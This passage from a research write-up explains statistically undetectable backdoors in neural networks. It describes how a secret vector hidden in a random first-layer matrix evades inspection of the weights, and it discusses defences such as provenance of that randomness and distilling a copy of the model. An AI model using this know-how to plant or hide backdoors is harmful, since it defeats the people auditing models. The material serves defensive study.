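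Hiding a backdoor from someone who has the weights is harder, because they might spot the check that triggers it. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, note that Goldwasser and colleagues managed this only for networks with one hidden layer. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues extended the result in 2024 to a class of deeper networks and language models. They used indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can tell which of two identically behaving programs was scrambled. This technique is still far too slow for practical use. The proof also requires models without backdoors to contain scrambled programs, so it doesn't show that an ordinary language model can hide a backdoor this way.

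Bogdanov and colleagues' own result covers more natural networks. The first layer multiplies the input by a fixed matrix $A$ of random numbers, which compresses $n$ whole numbers into $m$. The later layers can learn freely, provided that they never stretch or shrink distances too much. The attacker picks a secret vector $z$ and generates a matrix for which $Az$ is almost zero, so that

$$A(x+z) \approx Ax$$

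for every input $x$. The rest of the network then gives $x$ and $x+z$ nearly the same output. Without $z$, finding any pair that comes close is as hard as problems that underlie modern encryption.

The total variation distance between the honest and backdoored models is about $\sqrt{m/n}$. This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities they give any event. With $n = 10{,}000$ inputs compressed to $m = 100$ numbers, and ignoring slowly growing factors, it is 0.1. An inspector starting from even odds could then tell which model it was at most 55% of the time, even with all the weights and unlimited computing power. Finding a vector like $z$ wouldn't prove tampering either, because honest matrices have them too.

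This is the strongest guarantee of stealth, but it isn't enough for a generative backdoor, because it makes two different inputs give the same output without letting the attacker choose that output. In a face generator, two noise vectors would produce the same face, which harms nobody. The technique might help disguise an anomaly from a detector that measures distances, if the detector had the right kind of first layer.

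### Retraining, provenance and copying

Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor lies entirely in the fixed first layer, so retraining the later layers doesn't remove it. Replacing the first layer with new random numbers removes it, but the rest of the network must then be retrained.

Ordinary provenance checks would also miss this backdoor. The training data, the code for later layers and every weight update can be exactly what an honest supplier would have used, and a customer could rerun the training from the supplied first layer and get the same model. The only difference is in how the supplier drew the random numbers. Provenance checks can defeat the backdoor only if they cover those numbers too, so the customer should choose them or take them from a public source that neither side controls.

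A defender can also copy the suspect model without deciding whether it has a backdoor, by training a new generator to reproduce its outputs on ordinary noise. If the suspect matches an honest generator outside the trigger region, the probability that the copy differs from one made from the honest generator is again at most $np$, which is tiny. This holds even for a backdoor that no inspection could find. With language models, the defender should train the copy only on written answers, since Mansurov and colleagues found that token probabilities can pass a backdoor on.

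Real backdoors also change ordinary outputs slightly, which may be enough to leave a trace. When Rawat and colleagues copied their MNIST generators, none of the copies reproduced the devil's face, but given the trigger, the BAAAN and TrAIL copies still produced something unusually close to it. Their outputs were at distances of 1,418 and 980 from the face, while the closest of a million ordinary digits was at 1,820. The ReD and ReX copies' outputs were farther away, at about 2,300.

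Copying also takes a lot of computation. Rawat and colleagues doubt that it would be practical for a model as large as StyleGAN, and a company with enough computing power to do it might not have needed to download the generator.
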